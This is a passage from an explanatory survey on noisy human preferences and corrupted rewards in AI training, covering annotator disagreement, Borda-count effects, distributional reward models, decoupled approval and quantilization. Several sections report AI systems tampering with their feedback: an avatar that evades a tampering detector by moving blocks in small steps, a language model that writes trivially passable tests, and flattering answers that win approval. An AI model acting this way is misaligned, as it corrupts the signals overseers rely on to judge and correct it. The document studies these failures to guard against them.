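Other researchers treat the same kind of data as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on public preference datasets and estimated that the share of noisy labels ranged from very small to nearly 50%. Cleanlab flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. A sincere minority vote also gets low probability, so Cleanlab, like any method that removes unlikely labels, can't distinguish it from an error.

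Some direct evidence from a related task counts against carelessness as the explanation for disagreement. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, in which three crowdworkers labeled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 42.6% of the test posts with disagreement, annotators differed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. On these posts, the words highlighted by annotators who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those highlighted by annotators who chose the same label (an average of 0.59 and 0.57, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1). People who had misread a post would probably have highlighted different words.

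Indecision also contributes to disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read two answers before choosing between them. Those who went back and forth at least twice disagreed with others more often, while those who agreed were more likely to reread.

### How reward models treat a split

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model with one score per answer can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two answers' scores. The best-fitting gap is 0 both when everyone finds the answers equally good and when half the annotators strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

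In practice, reward models may not even shrink the gap between two responses' rewards when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the size of this gap could identify new pairs that strongly split annotators. They measured how often a method ranks a random split pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 50%. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on majority votes scored 45.8% on MultiPref and 48.2% on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual vote did not help.

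Another of their models learned to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, combined across annotators. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, 0.86 when most called it a tie, and 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favor one side of a dispute almost as firmly as it favors an answer everyone likes. Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't solve this. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on.

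Muhumuza and colleagues found similar overconfidence in classifiers trained on HateXplain. A classifier trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of the posts on which annotators had agreed and 58% of the others. Its confidence averaged 71% even when it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive. Giving each annotator a separate output and averaging the outputs reduced this confidence to 50%, but also lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 55%. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, although three other annotators might have reached a different majority.

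Annotators may also accept several answers when the training data record only one winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. For each prompt, three participants rated the same three answers. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. The researchers illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

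Chua and colleagues attribute such results to different cultural and historical perspectives, but the 79% is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. Even if every rating had been an independent random draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show how much a single winner leaves out, since one set of answers had majority support on 73 prompts but won on only 14.

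A reward model scores every answer, so it need not discard the other answers. They are lost mainly during policy training, when a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model lets training magnify small differences between scores.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect a preference the annotator already had. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind.

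Some annotators in the PRISM dataset scored an identical answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement failures and 2% as real but unsettled preferences. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

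These percentages describe only cases selected for being inconsistent. The classification also depends partly on content, because Ghafouri and colleagues count an unstable rating as a non-attitude when the content offers no plausible basis for a preference. Unstable ratings of greetings are therefore non-attitudes almost by definition.

PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, includes pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. On these pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

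The Boltzmann model can represent a weak preference. It treats an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a small reward gap between the options, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable. They object to treating all instability this way, because some of it depends on wording or order, and some responses contain no information about values. They argue that even a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, would mix cases that need different treatment, and that the errors are skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

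The rating scale could explain part of that relationship. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can rarely be inconsistent by 15 points, so harsh raters will look more reliable whether or not they judge better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent annotators improves the reward model.

A preference-swapping experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* suggests that people are only weakly committed to their choices. Fifty participants chose between AI answers and then explained their choices on a separate page. In a fifth of the trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. However, forgetting a choice doesn't prove that it was arbitrary. Some explanations still matched the original answer even when the participant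 reported nothing wrong.

Retesting measures stability more directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 10 people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). If all the comparisons were equally hard and the two choices independent, people who pick their favored answer 80% of the time would match themselves 68% of the time. So these annotators seem to have preferences, though the sample is small and the weak preferences are barely more stable than the 50% expected from random choices.

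### Hidden context and the Borda count

Even when preferences are stable, pooling them can give a reward that few people would endorse. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed or what distracted them. In the paper's notation, an answer a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, but the reward model must give each answer a single score that doesn't depend on z.

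Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry learning ranks answers by their Borda count rather than by their average utility over all contexts, which would be one natural choice. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that it beats another answer when the context is random and every pair is equally likely to come up.

We can see why from the condition for the best fit. At the scores that make the data most probable, raising or lowering any one score slightly must not improve the fit. For each answer a, this requires

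Σ σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ P(a beats b)

where s is the learned score and both sums run over the other answers b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts, and the right side is the number in the data. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answers with more wins must get the higher scores. How much anyone cared about a win doesn't enter the formula.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. It can mention or omit the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students have higher incomes and find the information slightly annoying, while the other 20% need it badly. The following figures assume that each student follows the standard formula.

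| | Higher-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of mentioning the grant | −1 | +10 | +1.2 on average |
| Chance of preferring the answer that mentions it | 26.9% | over 99.9% | 41.5% |

Mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units on average, but annotators prefer it in only 41.5% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.34 units lower than leaving it out. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of leaving it out by about 31.

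The minority loses because votes don't measure how strong a need is. If the grant information were worth 3 units to low-income students instead of 10, the average value of mentioning it would fall to −0.2, so leaving it out would be right. But the share of comparisons won by mentioning it would barely change, from 41.5% to 40.6%. If students never erred, the vote would be 80 to 20 in both cases, and no algorithm could distinguish the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

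One sufficient condition for the two rankings to agree is that people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, as they might with ordinary random error. The grant example violates this condition because opinions vary much more about one answer than about the other.

The Borda count can also depart from majority rule. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats red by three votes to two, but across all the pairs red wins 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. A reward model would therefore favor red, but it would favor blue if green were left out of the comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how adding near-copies of an existing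 option exposes the same weakness. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore determine what the policy learns.

It also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best falsely ranked red last, blue would win 6 votes, green 5 and red 4.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility can be lost. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows the standard formula with the same β. If each user provides only one comparison, the distortion of any method is at least

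(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β at 5, the lowest achievable distortion is about 2.5, so in some populations even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average utility. RLHF does worse: its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay near its starting point, and has no limit if the pairs are sampled in certain correlated ways. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in head-to-head votes. Its distortion is roughly β/2 even under these conditions.

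These results don't imply that a developer should always follow the strongest preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that serving the group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits the influence of such groups, although no one decided that it should.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

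Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The spread s represents variation between contexts, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate.

The algorithm can learn the spread of an answer's reward because divisive answers have an unusual pattern of wins and losses. Suppose an answer's mean reward is 2 units above that of a rival whose spread is 0.5. If the answer's own spread is also 0.5, annotators prefer it 99.8% of the time. If its spread is 2, they prefer it only 83% of the time, but they also choose it more often over answers with a higher mean reward.

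The test of the method used a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include the criterion, so the criterion was hidden context. A standard reward model trained on the combined data was then tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts.

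The distributional model did worse when the researchers scored answers by their mean reward, ranking the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time. But the scores for harmful answers tended to be widely spread, because these answers rated well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness. When the researchers scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, a pessimistic estimate, the rate fell to 13.4%. With either score, the model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. A model trained only on harmlessness judgements had a rate of 3.7%, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers tested how the reward models ranked given answers, and did not train a policy against them.

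A developer could also treat a wide spread as a warning and have the system ask for clarification or refer the question to a person. On Zhang and colleagues' measure of how well models identify disputes, where guessing scores 50%, their best distributional models scored 61.5% on MultiPref and 64.8% on HelpSteer2. That is better than standard reward models, but a system relying on these models would still miss many disputes or raise many false alarms.

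Pessimism doesn't always protect a minority. In the grant example, suppose we set the value of leaving the grant out to 0 for everyone. Mentioning it is then worth −1 to most students, so its 1st percentile is −1 and the pessimistic rule favors leaving it out. If we instead set the value of mentioning it to 0, leaving it out is worth −10 to low-income students, and the rule favors mentioning it. Both descriptions predict the same comparisons, so we can't tell from the votes which answer is risky.

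Fang and colleagues identify a further ambiguity, since doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged. This doesn't affect which answer has the best 1st percentile, but it matters if a system should raise an alarm whenever the spread exceeds a fixed limit. They prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer resolve the ambiguity, one for clearing a low bar and one for clearing a high bar. For example, an answer with an 84% chance of clearing a bar at 0 and a 50% chance of clearing a bar at 1 must have a mean of 1 and a spread of about 1. In their experiments, the extra labels came from other reward models or AI judges, whose biases could affect the result.

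### What agreement can hide

A distributional model can only detect biases that annotators don't share. In the earlier example, judgements favored the wrong answer in polished pairs as heavily as they favored the right one in plain pairs, so the two kinds of pair show the same amount of disagreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that when annotators work under the same stressful conditions, quality checks based on agreement would not remove a bias that those conditions cause in all of them. Retesting can also miss a shared bias. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may pass every consistency check while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

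With small panels, it is also hard to tell whether a lone dissenter made a mistake or holds a different view. Suppose everyone agrees about a set of pairs, but each annotator has a 10% chance of clicking the wrong button. Panels of three will then split on 27% of the pairs. Randomly chosen panels of three will split just as often if nobody clicks the wrong button but 10% of annotators hold the opposite view. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own data, where each post has only three labels.

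*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends that creators of evaluation datasets consider using more annotators per item. That would give a better estimate of how many people dissent, but if 10 out of 100 dissent, all 10 could still have made mistakes. To distinguish mistakes from real disagreement, a developer has to check whether the same people dissent again on similar questions, which requires individual labels with annotator identifiers. According to Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or combine the votes into a single label.

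## Rewards that may be corrupted anywhere

Comparing annotators can't expose an error that they all share. A learner could instead treat any judgement as possibly wrong, without assuming anything about which ones are. Everitt and colleagues, who described the house robot with the faulty reward sensor, showed that such a learner can guarantee very little without further assumptions. Even a strict limit on the number of wrong rewards doesn't protect ordinary learning methods. Judging each situation from several places can help, as can choosing at random among high-scoring options.

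### A model of corrupt rewards

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, such as the rooms a robot can be in, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Every state has a reward, here between 0 and 1, and the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, which converts the true reward of a state into the reward the learner observes:

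r̂(s) = Cₛ(r(s))

Here r(s) is the true reward of state s, r̂(s) is the observed reward, and Cₛ is the state's corruption function. The learner observes s and r̂(s), but never r(s). In the shower, the short circuit turns every true reward into 1, so Cₛ(x) = 1 for any x. In the kitchen, the sensor works, so Cₛ(x) = x. A state's corruption function never changes.

The model also covers human feedback if we treat each possible answer from a language model as a state and the overseer's misjudgement of that answer as the state's corruption function.

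### Why no policy is safe in every world

Call each combination of environment, true reward and corruption function a world, and suppose that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. Their no-free-lunch theorem works by pairing each world with one in which the true reward is reversed:

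1. Take any world, and build a second one with the same states and actions but a true reward of 1 − r(s). Choose its corruption function so that it undoes the reversal and then applies the original corruption. The observed rewards in the two worlds are now identical.
2. A policy can react only to what it observes, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. If it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the reversed one.
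3. Let M be the most that any policy could earn in the original world, and m the least. The policy's regret there is M − G. In the reversed world the most that any policy could earn is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G), which is G − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Now start from the world where M − m is largest. No policy could have a larger regret than that in any world, so every policy's worst case is at least half of it.

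For example, suppose the robot's sensor reports a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. The shower reading may be the only corrupt one, with a true reward of 0 there. In the reversed world, the true reward is 1 in the shower and 0.4 in the kitchen, so only the kitchen reading is corrupt.

| What the robot does for 100 steps | Regret if the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 0.6 | Regret if the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.4 |
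|---|---|---|
| Stays in the shower | 60 | 0 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 60 |
| Splits its time equally | 30 | 30 |

Every row adds up to 60, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 30.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, makes the same point with a game that has two buttons, only one of which pays. A scorekeeper reports the result of each press, and after four rounds the reports flip. Either the buttons swapped or the scorekeeper began to report the opposite of every result, and both explanations predict the same reports from then on.

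The theorem depends on treating reversed worlds as possible, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof depended on the anti-rational planner. It doesn't apply if a developer rules those worlds out. The theorem is therefore a reason to state some assumption about the errors, but it doesn't imply that feedback is useless.

### When only a few rewards are corrupt

One such assumption is that most rewards are correct. Everitt and colleagues allow at most q corrupt states, much as other researchers limit the share of corrupted comparisons. Designers may also know that some states are safe, for example because they have checked the sensors in their own lab. All the other states are risky. (Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that observed rewards are always close to true ones, but the shower and the boat race both break that assumption, since the observed reward there is high and the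 true reward is low or zero.)

To strengthen their negative result, they also make the environment easy. The learner can reach every state and stay there for any length of time. High rewards are also common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on for every level.

They then compare two learners. One simply maximizes the observed reward. The other treats the observed reward as mere evidence. It starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible world, updates it as rewards come in, and then maximizes the expected true reward. This second learner has no wish to stand in the shower if it believes the sensor is broken there. Yet Everitt and colleagues prove that there are cases where both learners suffer an average regret per step of

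1 − 1/n

where n is the number of risky states. With 10 risky states the regret is 0.9, and with 100 it is 0.99, when the largest conceivable regret is 1.

For example, suppose there are ten rooms, at most two of which have corrupt sensors, and the learner can walk from any room to any other. It visits them all and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, one in each room. Suppose it then settles in the room that shows 1.0. It would have observed the same rewards if two sensors were corrupt, so that the room showing 1.0 was really worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 was really worth 1.0. In that case it would still settle in the room that shows 1.0, and would lose 0.9 at every step.

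A more suspicious learner does no better. If its prior leads it to distrust the highest reading and settle in the room that shows 0.7, there is also a world where that room is worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 is worth 1.0. Safe rooms don't help either, because in this construction they all have the lowest reward.

The construction requires at least two corrupt states, one that looks better than it is and one that looks worse. For the learner that treats reward as evidence, it also requires a prior that gives every world some probability and, in at least one world, leads the learner to prefer a single state after seeing every reward. Some very uniform priors leave several states tied, but almost all priors, in a precise mathematical sense, meet the condition. For the learner that maximizes observed reward, the only further requirement is that a single state shows the highest reward.

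This theorem is about the worst world rather than the typical one. The learner that treats reward as evidence makes the best choice available according to its prior, and it fails in a world it considered less likely. Someone who trusts the prior need not be alarmed. But a prior about an unfamiliar sensor or overseer may be little more than a guess, and more experience won't correct it if the possible worlds produce the same observations.

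### Judging a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues therefore studied decoupled feedback, in which the learner can also receive information about states other than its current one. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should spend time in the shower.

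Their smallest example has two states, with true rewards of 0 and 1. The learner knows at most one state is corrupt. In the table, the bracketed numbers are the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, and a question mark means the learner receives no information.

| Type of feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
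| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the learner observes the same pair of rewards from both states. If that pair were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, and the learner knows they aren't. With ordinary feedback, the learner observes each reward from only one state, so either observation could be wrong. It can rule out only (1, 0), because then both observations would be wrong.

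The general theorem is that the learner can find out every true reward if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, it can rely on a majority vote. If q is 3 and the learner has seven views of a state, at most three are wrong, so at least four are right and agree. Under the theorem's condition, the average regret of the learner that treats reward as evidence falls to zero over time.

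The proof guarantees success in finite time, but its method is impractical because the learner moves at random until it has seen every state from every available viewpoint. With 10 states, 4 actions and an average of at most 5 steps to get from any state to any other, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

Everitt and colleagues consider which existing kinds of feedback could meet the condition. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the learner can hear them in many places. A supervisor can evaluate a situation carefully when the robot is back in the lab. Watching a person act is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one example, a learner that always misperceives the person's actions in one room concludes that the person wants to stay there, and it has no evidence from elsewhere to contradict this. They suggest that combining several sources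 is likely safest.

A learner can misread even conclusive evidence. Nik Khah gave language models the button game with one verified record, which showed a round's true reward beside the reward the scorekeeper had reported. A scorekeeper that starts lying in this game never stops, so one record is enough to tell whether it is lying. Qwen2.5-72B identified the lying scorekeeper every time, but when nothing had changed, it also accused an honest one 38% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 26% of the time. Both models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first, so current models that reason at length may do much better.

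*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) turned decoupling into a training method. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. It carries out one, the overseer scores the other, and training reinforces only the scored action. Suppose the policy tampers with its feedback in 10% of steps, and tampering adds 10 points to the next score. In ordinary training, the tampering action gets those 10 points every time. With decoupling, any scored action gets them in 10% of cases, which adds 1 point on average. Training depends on differences between actions, so the extra point cancels out.

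In one experiment, an avatar collects apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks encodes the score it receives as feedback, so the avatar can change its score by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector suspects tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
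| Approval of the action the policy takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the avatar can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, in which the overseer scores the long-term merit of each action and the policy maximizes only its next score. This removed the incentive to set up chances to tamper later. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the rate at which an avatar with no incentive to tamper bumped into the blocks. The penalty failed because the policy learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector missed. However, the approval scores came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, so this overseer was accurate from the start.

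*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar form of approval to language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that trivial code could pass. When its reward for writing tests no longer depended on how the code did later, it stopped writing such tests, and its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The method only prevents plans that take several steps. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't stop a chatbot from flattering its user, because a single flattering answer wins approval at once.

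A learner without a second viewpoint can sometimes find corrupt states by comparing neighboring states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually, by no more than 1 unit per step in its grid worlds. If a square shows a reward of 11 and its neighbors show 6 and 7, then either the square or its neighbors must be corrupt. The algorithm ranks squares by how badly their rewards conflict with the rest, then discards the worst until no conflicts remain. It replaces each discarded reward with the lowest value consistent with the neighboring rewards.

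In two small grids, this method earned the best possible true reward of 64, while learning directly from the observed rewards earned 48. The method took about twice as many episodes as learning from the true rewards. It works only when the rewards in corrupt states conflict with those in other states more than the rewards in uncorrupted states do, and it requires knowing how quickly true reward can change.

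### Choosing at random among high scores

If the learner can't get better evidence, it can still avoid relying entirely on one state. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, in which the system picks at random from a top share of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem this addresses with a system tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is probably safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

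In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the learner visits every state, then picks at random among those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Under the assumption that high rewards are common, a share of at least 1 − δ of all states will qualify. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case these are all worth 0. If |S| is the number of states, the chance of picking a sound one is then at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|), and a sound one is worth at least δ. The average reward is therefore at least

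δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|))

Raising δ makes each sound choice more valuable but leaves fewer states to choose from, so the corrupt ones make up a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives a regret of at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Highest chance of picking a corrupt state | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
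| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 32% | 0.53 |

With two corrupt states out of 100, the randomizing learner's regret is at most 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the two learners that settle on one state. Randomness helps because, in the worst case, the corrupt states are the ones a predictable learner will go to. It would have no such advantage if the corrupt states were chosen at random.

The guarantee weakens quickly as more states are corrupted. When high rewards are this common, a learner that ignores the feedback and picks a state at random earns at least 0.5 on average, so its regret is at most 0.5. That is better than the quantilizer's bound once more than about 8.6% of states are corrupt. The quantilizer may do better than its bound, which counts every uncorrupted state as worth only δ, but the calculation shows how much the method depends on corruption being rare.

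The learner must also choose randomly among states rather than actions. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to the shower and one leads to an equally attractive kitchen. A policy that adds randomness to its actions will still spend nearly all its time in the shower, while a quantilizer picks each room half the time. When the learner can't stay in one place, it has to choose among policies that earn their reward in different states. Everitt and colleagues define a quantilizer for this case but say it needs far too much data and computing power to be practical.

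They tested the idea on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and nearly always takes the one with the highest estimate. Softmax is a version that takes actions with higher estimates more often.

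| Learner | 1 good tile | 2 good tiles | 4 good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

An even choice among the high-scoring tiles would earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72. The quantilizers came close to these values with two or four good tiles but fell short with one, by a wide margin at the higher thresholds. Results varied greatly between runs, so a good average can include many runs in which the learner earned almost nothing. The regret bound doesn't apply to these grids, because most tiles have a low reward.

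### Where the safe options come from

A language model can write too many different answers for anyone to count the corrupt ones, so the share of corrupt answers is meaningful only relative to some starting distribution, such as the answers people would write. Carey (2019) analyzed this version in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The quantilizer ranks people's demonstrations by observed reward and imitates the top fraction, p. It therefore takes any action at most 1/p times as often as people do. If people's actions cause an average harm of k that the observed reward leaves out, the quantilizer's average harm of this kind is at most k/p. For example, imitating the top tenth can make this harm up to ten times as large.

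This holds if the observed reward may overrate actions but never underrates them. If it underrates them by a limited amount, the guarantee is weaker but still the best available. Carey shows that when the observed reward can underrate good actions without limit, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee. The demonstrations may be good because of something the observed reward misses, and the top tenth may lack it.

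In Carey's experiments, quantilizers beat reinforcement learning in all three tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball without a known trick for trapping the ball. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory predicted an advantage.

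Best-of-N sampling, a common technique with language models, has a similar limit built in. The model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so the chance of giving any particular answer is at most N times what it was before. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that true reward rises at first as N grows and then collapses. The paper's remedy requires somebody to measure true reward on a sample of answers once in advance, then uses those measurements to choose N or the strength of a softer selection rule.

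Softer selection helped robots less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 75 candidate actions at a time and compared always taking the top-scoring action with choosing randomly but favoring higher scores. No setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

Theory supports limiting optimization more strongly than these experiments do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a capable enough agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing an imperfect reward, unless that reward carries an astronomical amount of information about the true one. An agent that stays close to policies that were good without any feedback can still improve on them, but developers have to weigh that protection against lost performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI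 Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it restricts good plans as much as bad ones.

All of these methods also need a starting distribution that someone has reason to trust, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where it would come from. A model trained to imitate trustworthy people is an obvious candidate, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such a model and still act very differently from those people. The model gives some probability to things they would never do, because it was trained on too little data to rule them out.

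### Faulty sensors and biased people

Everitt and colleagues had faulty sensors in mind when they proved that decoupled feedback works. They say that an irrational human, or a supervisor who misjudges situations, probably calls for different assumptions. A sensor's error depends on where the learner is when it receives the information. The short circuit affects what the robot measures in the shower, but not what it hears in the kitchen. An overseer's bias usually depends instead on what the overseer is judging. An annotator who overrates polished answers will do so wherever and whenever the question arrives, so every rating of a polished answer has the same error, and a majority vote will have it too.

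The method that Uesato and colleagues tested has the same gap. It assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every score, whichever action the policy asks about. They accept that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and that it fails when an action raises scores only for questions about that action. It therefore fails for a polished wrong answer, which raises only its own score.

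For human feedback, we could apply the same idea to people instead of places. A majority of 2q + 1 judges will be right about an answer if at most q of them misjudge it. But a bias that most judges share breaks this condition, and length may have biased the lawyers who compared legal documents in this way.

With human feedback, the equivalent of a safe state is a judgement that a developer has good reason to trust, such as a slow expert review or a comparison with a known answer. But an overseer may be less biased on the items a developer can check than on the rest. In the button game, one verified record was enough only because the scorekeeper either always lied or never lied.

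Searching for spikes in the observed reward is also unlikely to work for many biases. If an overseer gives slightly more credit for each extra sentence, the observed reward changes as gradually as the true one, and no answer's reward stands out from those of similar answers.

Quantilization is less sensitive to the source of an error, as Everitt and colleagues point out, because it relies only on how many options are corrupt. It can therefore protect against a rare mistake that a policy would otherwise seek out, but it amplifies the mistakes caused by a widespread bias. Suppose a starting policy writes plain right answers 80% of the time and polished wrong ones 20% of the time, and the overseer scores the right answers 1 and the wrong ones 2. Picking from the top half of the policy's answers raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 40%, and picking from the top fifth makes every answer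 wrong. If the polished wrong answers had been only 0.1% of the total, picking from the top tenth would have given a wrong answer just 1% of the time.

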